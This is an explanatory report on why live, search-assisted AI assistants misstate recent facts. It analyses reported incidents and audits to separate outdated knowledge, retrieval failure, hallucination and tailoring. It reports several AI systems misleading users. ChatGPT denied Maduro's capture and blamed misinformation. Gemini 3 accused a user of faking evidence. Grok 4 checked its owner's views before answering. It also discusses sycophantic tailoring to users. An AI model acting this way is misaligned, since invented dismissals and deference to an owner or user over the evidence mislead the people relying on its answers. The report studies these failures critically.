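# Why a live AI assistant got a recent fact wrong: telling outdated knowledge, retrieval failure, hallucination and tailoring to the user apart

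## How a search-assisted chatbot answers, and four ways it gets recent facts wrong

A live assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a chatbot that can search the web or another collection of documents before it answers. It runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

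Knowledge cutoffs are, at best, months behind the current date. According to Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model was released on 1 September 2026 with reliable knowledge up to June 2026. At that time, Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, cheaper model with a cutoff of February 2025. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for one of the company's strongest models.

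Web search is meant to fill this gap. In the general technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Live assistants still get recent facts wrong. Some, for example, denied that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured. Readers can seldom tell what caused such an error from the wrong statement alone.

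In an invented example, Prime Minister Adler leaves office in September 2026 and Berg takes over. In December a user asks a live assistant, "Who heads this government?" The assistant answers "Adler" or, on another occasion, "Castel", a politician who never held the post.

### From the question to the cited answer

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, describes the simplest arrangement, in which a retriever fetches a fixed set of passages once for the user's question and the model writes an answer from them. The search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer can let the model control the search instead. *SoK* formalises this as a loop with a working memory that starts with the user's question. At each step, the model uses the memory to choose whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. The system adds any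 search results and conclusions from reasoning to the memory. When the model stops, it writes the answer from what the memory then holds. The answer can therefore draw only on the model's trained weights and the working memory, which includes the user's own words.

To answer "Who heads this government?", the system has to determine which government the user means and what date the question applies to. The word "this" refers to a government mentioned earlier in the conversation. The date has to come from outside the model's weights, for example from the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a slot for the current date and time. If the model takes "heads" to mean the head of state, every later stage will concern the wrong person.

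The next step is search routing, the automatic decision about whether a question triggers a search and how much effort the search gets. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, lists the triggers for Claude: recent events, current prices and scores, explicit requests to look something up, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed. Claude answers directly when asked for established facts, mathematics or creative writing. By that list, a question about a head of government should trigger a search. The threshold differs a great deal between products. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To find out how much developers' instructions contribute,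 they swapped the search instructions of two OpenAI models. o4-mini went from 634 searches to 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, and GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to 169 under o4-mini's. Most of the gap between the two models remained under either set of instructions, so the model affected how often it searched more than the instructions did.

The wording of a question seems to matter too. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which were later than the models' training data as far as they could tell. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Each model's score was the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus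 the share on which it should have searched but did not. These two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 questions without one. The questions were sorted by cue only after the fact, so those without one may have been harder, and a wrong answer after a search also lowers the score. Still, "Who heads this government?" contains neither a year nor a word like "current", so it falls in the riskier group.

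When the model searches, it rewrites the question as one or more queries. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The new terms come partly from the conversation and partly from earlier results. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, saved memories (details kept from earlier chats) and the user's approximate location can also shape a query. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, the model may search for vegan ones. A user's mistake could enter a query in the same way. If a user writes about "Adler's government", the model may include Adler's name in the query and get back pages about Adler.

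A search engine then ranks the candidates. Amani and colleagues report that the engines behind the four platforms returned few results and strongly favoured particular domains. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for certain business and education customers in which ChatGPT reads OpenAI's indexed and cached copies of pages instead of the live web. A copy from August would still show Adler in office.

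How closely the assistant reads search results depends on the mode. In the quick, non-reasoning mode that OpenAI offers developers, the model sends the query to the search tool and answers from the top results, without planning. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and look for text within it. OpenAI logs these as separate actions, which helps anyone who later has to work out what went wrong.

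The selected text then enters the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's basic tool loads every search result into it. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a small program to filter the results, which could discard the one passage about Berg. Each result includes the date the site was last updated, but a site updated yesterday can still contain a sentence from last year. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error message. Models also frequently overlook relevant material in the middle of long inputs, as Mishra and colleagues note.

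Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. In Google's interface for its Gemini models, each citation links a span of the answer to a web address. The link identifies a page that the assistant associates with that text, but does not establish where the model got the information. Amani and colleagues traced some claims to pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. Other claims matched no retrieved page and were often wrong. These probably came from the model's parametric knowledge.

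### Four causes of one wrong name

A stale-memory error is a wrong answer that was once true and comes from parametric knowledge. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) checked whether answers were once true using dated lists of office-holders, coaches, chairs and owners from Wikidata, an open database. A fact has drifted if the holder recorded at the model's cutoff differs from the current one. A wrong answer about a drifted fact can name the holder at the cutoff, an earlier holder, or someone not on the list. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they used a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the office at the cutoff, but the governor in 2024 was Shapiro. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so a model's memory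 can be older than its official cutoff suggests.

Retrieval error covers four different faults: the assistant runs no search, the search finds nothing relevant, it returns the wrong source, or it returns an outdated one. These faults are common. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a study of live products, failed retrieval accounted for 38.8% of errors and "source divergence" for another 32.7%. The latter label means that the search succeeded but brought back a page on the same topic with different details. In Hindi, for example, an English page often displaced the Hindi original and gave another figure. Nor does searching always help. When Amani and colleagues switched search off for the prompts on which each model had chosen to use it, the factuality score of GPT-5.3-chat fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, but that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 3.29 to 3.41.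 (An automated judge gave the scores, and it came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so the small rise deserves less trust than the large fall.)

A hallucination is a wrong answer that neither the retrieved documents nor any earlier state of the world supports. "Castel" looks like one, but Elbadry and colleagues warn that a name matching no recorded holder may reflect a gap in the list or a variant spelling. Searching can also lead a model to make up an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an unanswerable question, on which a model abstains without search but may attempt an incorrect answer with it. If Adler had resigned before parliament chose a successor, a page of speculation about Castel might have prompted a wrong answer in the same way.

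Tailoring occurs when a model changes its factual claims in response to cues about the user, while the evidence stays the same. When the model defers to a belief the user has stated or implied, this is usually called sycophancy.

| Cause | Where it enters | How the wrong name arises | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale memory | Writing the answer | The weights hold "Adler", and no passage displaces it | Later training data, or the new fact in the system prompt |
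| Retrieval error: no search | Search routing | The model treats the question as settled knowledge | A lower threshold for searching |
| Retrieval error: nothing relevant | Query writing, ranking | The query omits the country; the model falls back on "Adler" | Better queries, and a retry after empty results |
| Retrieval error: wrong source | Ranking, opening pages | A page about the ruling party names its leader, Castel | Better ranking, and a check that the page answers the question |
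| Retrieval error: outdated source | Ranking, placing passages | A cached profile from August names Adler | A fresher index, and dates next to passages |
| Hallucination | Writing the answer | The model produces "Castel" with no support anywhere | A rule that the answer needs a supporting passage |
| Tailoring | Writing the answer | The passages name Berg; the user writes that Adler is still in office, and the answer follows the user | Training that gives unsupported user claims less weight |

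The answer "Adler" is consistent with stale memory, several retrieval faults and tailoring. If the record of past holders is complete, the answer "Castel" rules out stale memory but none of the other causes.

### Tailoring and motivated error

An investigator can test for tailoring by keeping the evidence the same, changing the cue about the user, and checking whether the answer changes. In the running example, this would mean giving the same model the same article about Berg's swearing-in, once with a neutral question and once with "Adler is still prime minister, right?", and repeating each version many times, since the same input can produce different answers. Keeping the evidence the same matters because, on a live product, the user's remark can change the search query. The assistant may then answer "Adler" because it read different pages, which would be a retrieval error triggered by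 the user's remark.

A positive result shows that the model tailored its answer to the user, but not why. The error is motivated only if the model gave a wrong answer because it suited the user's apparent wishes, and not because evidence was missing or misjudged. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) distinguishes the user as a source, whose claim the model may treat as evidence about the world, from the user as an audience, whose approval training often rewards. Users sometimes know things that the weights lack, so a model that ignored every correction would be useless for recent facts. If the model is treating the claim as evidence, the same claim from a third party should also change its answer, and more so when that party seems reliable. If the model is accommodating its audience, its answer should depend on whether the user will see it. Shapira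 and colleagues argue that models are sycophantic about facts largely because they treat the user's claim as evidence, whereas the usual account is that they seek approval.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs its own fix, and a fix for the wrong cause may do nothing. A sentence in the system prompt can correct outdated knowledge. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the older prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. He adds that the line disappeared once the training cutoff had moved to January 2026. Anthropic has since used the same method for the June 2026 suspension of two of its own models, which happened after their successors' training data ended. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a more general instruction to give the latest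 information from before the cutoff about current officeholders, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, that text applies only to some chats with search turned off. It would do little for an assistant that had searched and read an old page about Adler.

Only a motivated error bears on the model's honesty. An assistant that repeats a cached page or gives too much weight to a confident user is mistaken, but its answer follows from the evidence as it weighed it. In a motivated error, the assistant would have answered "Berg" from the same evidence if it had nobody to please. Better search would not fix that, and a user who discovered it would have reason to doubt the assistant's answers on other subjects too.

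An error can have more than one cause. When a live assistant answers "Adler" from memory, the weights supplied the name and a missing or failed search left it uncorrected, so stale memory and retrieval error both apply. Even a good search may not displace the old name. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* attributes 8.2% of errors to models that overrode retrieved evidence with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. A user's mention of Adler can also make the old name more likely. Ablation, which means removing one component or input and measuring how the answer changes, works well when an error has a single cause. If the weights, a cached page and the user all favor Adler, removing any one of them may not change the answer.

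## Reported incidents of assistants denying or missing the news

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time, hours after the raid, the technology magazine WIRED asked four assistants why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, WIRED used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, a search product advertised as giving real-time answers.

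Gemini answered correctly. Claude balked at first, then searched the web and got it right. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise of the question and said Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".

These answers contain more than one kind of error. The claim that Maduro was in power had been true until that morning, so it could have come from the models' weights. The explanation about misleading headlines was false from the start, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, calls it a complete fabrication (Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*). Perplexity told the user that no "credible reporting" supported the event, although news agencies had already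 reported it. Sycophancy is an unlikely cause of either denial, because WIRED's question assumed the capture had happened and an assistant that deferred to the user would have agreed.

WIRED blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs and called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January it gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was "not stale data, but inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools", which this report calls search routing.

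Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something in the question's wording or context led the system to use less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on outdated data. That would also be a routing error. Dwyer's explanation is the only one in this incident from a company that could inspect its own logs, but it leaves open whether Perplexity ran a search at all.

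The disagreement is partly about who is responsible. If the error is attributed to the training cutoff, users have to remember that assistants may not know recent news. The Tow Center objects that users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a search runs. It calls it a product defect when a company advertises live search and the product does not use it for a plain question about current events.

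### What asking again can establish

The Tow Center's retest shows that the training cutoff cannot fully explain the error, because the answer changed even though the model's weights almost certainly lacked information about the capture on both days. But if ChatGPT did not search on Saturday, the cutoff was still part of the cause. Outdated knowledge and retrieval failure would then both have contributed, and the Tow Center's contrast between them would be too sharp.

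ChatGPT plausibly answered WIRED's question without searching. The question contained neither a year nor a word such as "recent", and Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that two commercial models did worse on news questions that lacked both. Amani and colleagues found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-chat, searched much less often than its competitors. But neither study tested the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used, and other explanations also fit the result of the retest.

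One possible explanation is that news coverage had grown. ChatGPT may have searched on Saturday morning and found only pages from before the raid. Gemini's correct answer, and Claude's after its search, show that some search tools could already find reports of the raid, but ChatGPT's might not have returned them.

OpenAI may also have changed the product. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading WIRED's query, found the problem gone, and inferred that OpenAI had patched it. He gives no direct evidence of a patch, and he would have seen the same result if ChatGPT had happened to run a search the second time. But a company can change an assistant's answers within hours without retraining the model, for example by adding a sentence to the system prompt or making the assistant search more often.

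The difference could also be chance. Suppose that ChatGPT fails on one in ten identical requests, and that each attempt is independent. After one failure, a retest would give the right answer 90% of the time, even if nothing about the web or the product had changed. Journalists tend to write about an assistant because it has failed, so chance alone would often produce a better answer on the second attempt. Random variation in routing would fit the Tow Center's account, but the model could also have searched both times and used the results only once.

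A Slashdot commenter reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all gave up-to-date answers on the afternoon of 3 January. If ChatGPT had still been failing half the time, there would have been only a one-in-eight chance of Marcus, this commenter and the Tow Center all getting correct answers from it. This suggests that failures were less common than that or that something had improved since the morning. The calculation is rough because the three used different accounts and perhaps different versions.

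*How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published by the Indian news outlet Republic World on 5 January, provides better support for the Tow Center. A journalist put the same series of questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. All but ChatGPT confirmed that Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but presented the reports as speculative. It then discussed the aftermath and agreed that the US had an interest in Venezuela's oil. When the journalist asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT replied that Trump was not the sitting president and that the event was fictitious.

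ChatGPT thus used current news for some questions in the series and denied it for another. Neither growing coverage nor a single patch can easily explain this, because the denial came after the answers based on news. ChatGPT may have decided separately for each question whether to search, and a question about international law sounds less like a request for news. But Republic World does not report which questions triggered a search. The first answer also points to a different fault, since ChatGPT had the reports and still doubted them.

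It is unclear which model made the remark about Trump. Republic World names GPT-5.2, with training data up to 31 August 2025. Trump had been president since January of that year, so the training data should have included this. CJR gives a September 2024 cutoff for WIRED's version, which would fit the mistake better. ChatGPT may have passed the question to an older model, or the newer one may have relied on older material in its training data.

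Republic World also calls ChatGPT sycophantic because it admitted its mistake only after the journalist corrected it. But the journalist was right, and accepting a true correction is not evidence of sycophancy.

A retest is more informative soon after the wrong answer, because the news, the product and the account are still the same. The user can tell the assistant to search and see whether the answer changes. Claude did something close to this unprompted on 3 January, when it balked and then searched within the same exchange. A correct answer after a forced search shows that the information could be found by searching. To conclude that a missing search caused the first error, the user also has to know that no search ran the first time.

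### Retests around a published correction

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used repeated questions more systematically. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutrally worded question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Many concerned images or videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight.

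This design partly solves the problem in the Maduro case, because Full Fact knew that one relevant page, its own article, had been added to the web between the two attempts. Some corrected answers cited that article. For instance, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission. A citation does not prove that the article changed the answer, but it makes retrieval of a new document a much more likely explanation than a lucky second attempt.

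Two other Gemini models still treated the Artemis image as real after the correction was online. They may not have searched, or they may have searched and either missed the article or disregarded it. Their answers alone don't show which happened.

A retest can also turn up a new error. When Full Fact first asked whether Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok correctly said no but attributed a false quotation to him. After publication, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Someone who checked only the quotation would have thought the answer had improved. Mamdani had taken office in January 2026, so the new error looks like outdated knowledge, although no log confirms it.

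OpenAI and Google both objected to the test. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection for software developers, and OpenAI said that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also criticized the prompts for containing links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI's two objections limit how far the results apply to consumer products. Google's retest is weaker evidence, because the company ran it only after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the corrections were already online. The retest therefore does not show what the website would have answered when the claims were new.

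Full Fact did not report a comparison group of claims that it asked about twice without publishing anything in between. Such a group would show how often answers change by themselves. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a separate Full Fact project that comes closer to measuring this. Staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. In a first analysis of 22 questions, they found outdated information presented as current and, in a handful of cases, clear failures of consistency. Daily answers let an investigator see whether a model switched once and stayed correct, as it would after a lasting fix, or kept alternating.

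### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. It insisted that the year was 2024 and, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, accused him of using fake images and engineered search results to trick it. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that once he turned the tool on, the model accepted the date and apologised for its earlier behaviour.

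The cause is much clearer here than in the Maduro case. The model relied on outdated knowledge, since its initial training data ran only through 2024 and Karpathy knew that it could not search. He then turned on search in the same conversation and changed nothing else. The model had rejected several attempts at persuasion before that, so it is less likely to have changed its answer by chance.

Gemini 3 dismissed evidence from the user but accepted the same fact from its own search tool. Distrust of users can protect a model from false claims, but in this case it prolonged the error. An assistant that doubts the user and has no search tool has no way to learn that its knowledge is out of date.

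A model without a date in its input has to infer one from its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this by asking for the latest instance of 18 recurring events. A model that names PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics, for example, implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. Models with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, refused 54% of these questions. When they did answer, the implied years lay closer to the training cutoff than those of the other models in the comparison. Gemini 3's insistence on 2024 fits that pattern. (Putting a date in the prompt has effects of its own, which benchmarks have measured.)

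### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

The search queries were visible in one case involving Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The screen showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel", Gizmodo reported. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. His log contained a search of Musk's account on the social network X for Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza.

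Users saw Grok check Musk's views in new chats where they hadn't mentioned him, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. One line of Grok's displayed reasoning read, "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The model was therefore adjusting to its owner rather than to anything the user had revealed, which falls outside tailoring as defined above. Howard also found that Grok did not run this search for less sensitive topics.

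Howard asked for an opinion, so "Israel" was not a factual error. The case matters because the log shows what influenced the answer. Before answering, Grok wrote a query that selected one person's posts. Without the log, a reader would have seen only one word and might have attributed it to training data, the balance of news coverage or a guess about the user.

Even this log does not show that Musk's posts changed the answer, because Grok also read other pages and might have answered "Israel" without the posts. Testing this would require asking the question many times with and without the posts blocked, then comparing the answers.

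### Visible sources and missing logs

When an assistant does not display its search queries, its citations can help narrow down the cause of an error. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides. ChatGPT's guide for an address in Missouri listed a US Senate race that did not exist. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that errors across the guides often came from cited websites that contained incorrect information and seemed to have been written with AI. In those cases the assistant had searched, and a reader could find the mistake on the cited page.

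Inconsistent routing remains the most plausible explanation for ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, but this is an inference from a few conversations. No public record shows whether ChatGPT ran a search in WIRED's conversation or, if it did, what the search returned, which would be the most useful evidence.

These incidents also don't show how common such errors are. Journalists have little reason to report a chatbot that gets the news right, and Full Fact's August article gives the number of major errors but not the number of answers checked. To estimate a rate, investigators have to choose the questions in advance and count the correct answers too. Some newsrooms have done this in audits, which found assistants naming Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

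## Audits of deployed assistants by journalists and researchers

An audit gives an error rate, which a collection of incidents does not. It may also reveal causes, depending on the questions and on how the graders sort the mistakes.

### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, built on an earlier BBC study to produce one of the largest such audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and some added local ones. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, meaning a fault that could materially mislead the user. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems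 in 20%.

The 20% figure covers both hallucinated details and outdated information, so it does not show which was more common. A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), distinguishes a fabricated fact, which the assistant seems to have made up, from an out-of-date statement, which may once have been true. It gives examples of each but no counts.

Out-of-date answers can have different causes. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, although Sweden had become the 32nd member in 2024. Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, so the error came from retrieving an outdated source. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the pope was, it named Francis, although the page it cited reported his death and named Leo XIV. Since ChatGPT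 had found the right page, the old name probably came from the model's weights, though it could also have come from another page in the search results. A fresher search index would have helped with the first error but probably not with the second.

The toolkit also files some outdated answers under other headings, so counting only its out-of-date category would miss them. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two NASA astronauts were expected back on Earth in February 2025, which the toolkit lists as an error of chronology. Copilot also cited a 2006 BBC page for a bird flu vaccine trial that it described as under way, which the toolkit lists under sourcing. Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it was "a misconception" that astronauts had been stuck in space, and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. The toolkit lists that answer under inappropriate tone,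 although it resembles ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

The toolkit also covers tailoring, under sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that the main target was the European Union. A line at the start of the prompt revealed the user's nationality, and the graders suspected that the assistants had adjusted their answers to it. But the answers came from two different assistants, which may also have used different news sources. The EBU calls such examples "suggestive" and notes that the study did not focus on leading questions.

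### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, goes further in sorting errors by cause. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the team collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services (Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, French for Africa, and English for the US and Canada). Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as the host city of a round of peace talks, and the wrong options included near misses. The team put all 2,100 questions to six models with the companies' own web search turned on, collecting 12,600 answers.

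Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. In 2024, the best systems scored in the low 80s on a comparable but easier test.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the models' accuracy, because the models can rule out options. To measure the effect, Suzgun and colleagues gave the models one day's questions from April 2026 both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70 or 71% without them, depending on which of three language models did the grading. The average loss was 16 to 17 points, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points on a smaller set of questions, and GPT-4o mini lost 22. Users don't normally supply a list of possible answers, so the accuracy without options is closer to what they would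 experience.

The audit's design also makes outdated answers less likely, so it tests search better than it tests for outdated knowledge. Every prompt stated the day's date, and most of the sample questions ask about details that had only just become news, so the model had no earlier answer to remember from training. A model may remember an old answer to "Who heads this government?" but not to "How many people watched this year's Super Bowl half-time show?"

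The team calls the six systems production systems but reached them through the companies' APIs. OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's trial, that an API differs from the ChatGPT most people use, also applies here. GPT-5 was also no longer OpenAI's latest model, since GPT-5.2 had come out two months earlier.

### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories. The last column below relates each category to the causes that this report distinguishes.

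| Category | Errors | Meaning | Causes it may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 (38.8%) | The search found nothing relevant, or too little | Retrieval error, with stale memory or hallucination filling the gap |
| Source divergence | 490 (32.7%) | The search found a page on the topic with different details | Wrong or outdated source |
| Answer formatting | 137 (9.2%) | The model had the right information but its response was malformed | None of the four; a by-product of the test |
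| Inference override | 123 (8.2%) | The model put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the evidence | Stale memory, faulty reasoning |
| Entity misbinding | 67 (4.5%) | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | Misreading |
| Reading comprehension | 49 (3.3%) | The model misread the right source | Misreading |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 (1.8%) | The model confused periods or gave outdated information | Stale memory, outdated source |
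| Qualifier binding | 23 (1.5%) | The model dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" | Misreading |

The first two categories make up 71.5% of the errors, or 79% excluding formatting errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck and that models almost always extract the right answer once they have the right source.

Their main example of source divergence is a question, asked in Hindi on 9 February, about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave seven percent. GPT-5 answered ten percent and cited a different website. According to the team, English-language maritime reports put the share at 10–12%. The team calls such answers "smart wrong" because they match the evidence the model consulted but not the article behind the question. This was not a hallucination, since GPT-5 did not make the number up.

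It is less clear that GPT-5 was factually wrong. The question did not mention the BBC, and a person who looked up the answer in an English trade publication might well have said ten percent too. The two figures may count different groups of mariners or come from different years. If they come from different years, GPT-5 either used an outdated source or gave a better answer than the answer key, depending on which figure is newer. GPT-5 may also have learned the ten percent figure in training and then cited a page that gave the same figure. Asking the question repeatedly with search turned off would help test this, since a figure learned in training should keep coming back.

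The mariners question is part of a wider pattern in which all six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% accuracy, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other services. The models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. The team sent its queries from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. Publishers' restrictions could also matter. The BBC blocks many AI companies from copying its site, and three of the six models cited it in at most 0.2% of cases, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. Even a good search engine can miss an article because the AI company respects the publisher's restrictions.

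#### Outdated and invented answers under other labels

Suzgun and colleagues think the 1.8% figure for temporal misalignment understates the role of outdated information, because each error received only one label and confusion about time often occurs within errors labelled source divergence. For example, a model may mistake an article's date for the date of the event. An outdated answer could also count as retrieval failure if the model searched, found nothing and fell back on memory.

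One of their examples may involve hidden outdated information. On 17 February they asked in Arabic how many residents of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir the authorities had evacuated because of floods. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. GPT-5 wrote that the number was 50,000, citing two reports with that figure in their headlines, and then chose the option "10,000". Evacuation counts tend to rise during a flood, so the 50,000 may have been an early count. The team instead presents the example as a case of a model turning to sources in another language.

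The list has no category for hallucination either. In another example, the team asked when a town councillor in British Columbia had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. According to the article, it was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro had read that the lockdown began at 13:20 and that the evacuation came more than two hours later. It inferred that he heard at about 15:30, but no source gave that time for the councillor's news. The search had missed the relevant detail and the model guessed, so the mistake was both a retrieval error and a hallucination.

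Inference override most resembles the Pope Francis error, in which the model had the right page and still gave the old name. It accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 5.8–9.7% of the other models'. But some overrides were reasonable. One BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the accepted figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles. The answer key used the article's figure, so a model that gave the accepted one was marked wrong. The team acknowledges that the question was ambiguous.

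#### How far to trust the labels

All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. In the remaining 141 cases all three disagreed, and a fixed order of priority decided the label. Even if that rule had wrongly assigned all 141 to the two retrieval categories, those categories would still cover 62% of the errors. The counts for the small categories are much less reliable. Temporal misalignment, for example, has 27 cases, far fewer than the 141 on which all three judges disagreed.

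Agreement between the judges would not prove them right, because they may make the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the judges, had made some of the errors itself. It is unclear which models the other two were, because the paper names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 in one place and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in another. Suzgun and colleagues had not yet compared the labels with human judgments and advise readers to treat the counts as approximate. They also had no access to the companies' search systems, so a label such as "retrieval failure" is an inference from the finished answer. An answer can look the same whether the search missed a page or the model failed to use it.

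No category covers tailoring to a user. The lack of one is not evidence of how common tailoring is, because the main test gave the models no information about who was asking or what that person believed.

### The same questions without search

Suzgun and colleagues also ran the English-language questions with search disabled. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 46 for Grok 4, with the other models in between. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per 25 daily questions. Without search, the models still answered 51–61% correctly, well above the 20% expected from random guessing. News stories often concern people and places that a model already knows about, which helps it guess.

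This ablation shows that the models needed search for many of these questions, but not that poor search caused the errors that remained when search was on. Comparing each model's two answers to the same question would help identify the cause. If a model gave the same wrong answer with and without search, the answer may have come from its memory. If it was right without search and wrong with it, the search results probably caused the error. The published comparison gives only totals, but the team has released the individual outputs, so other researchers could check.

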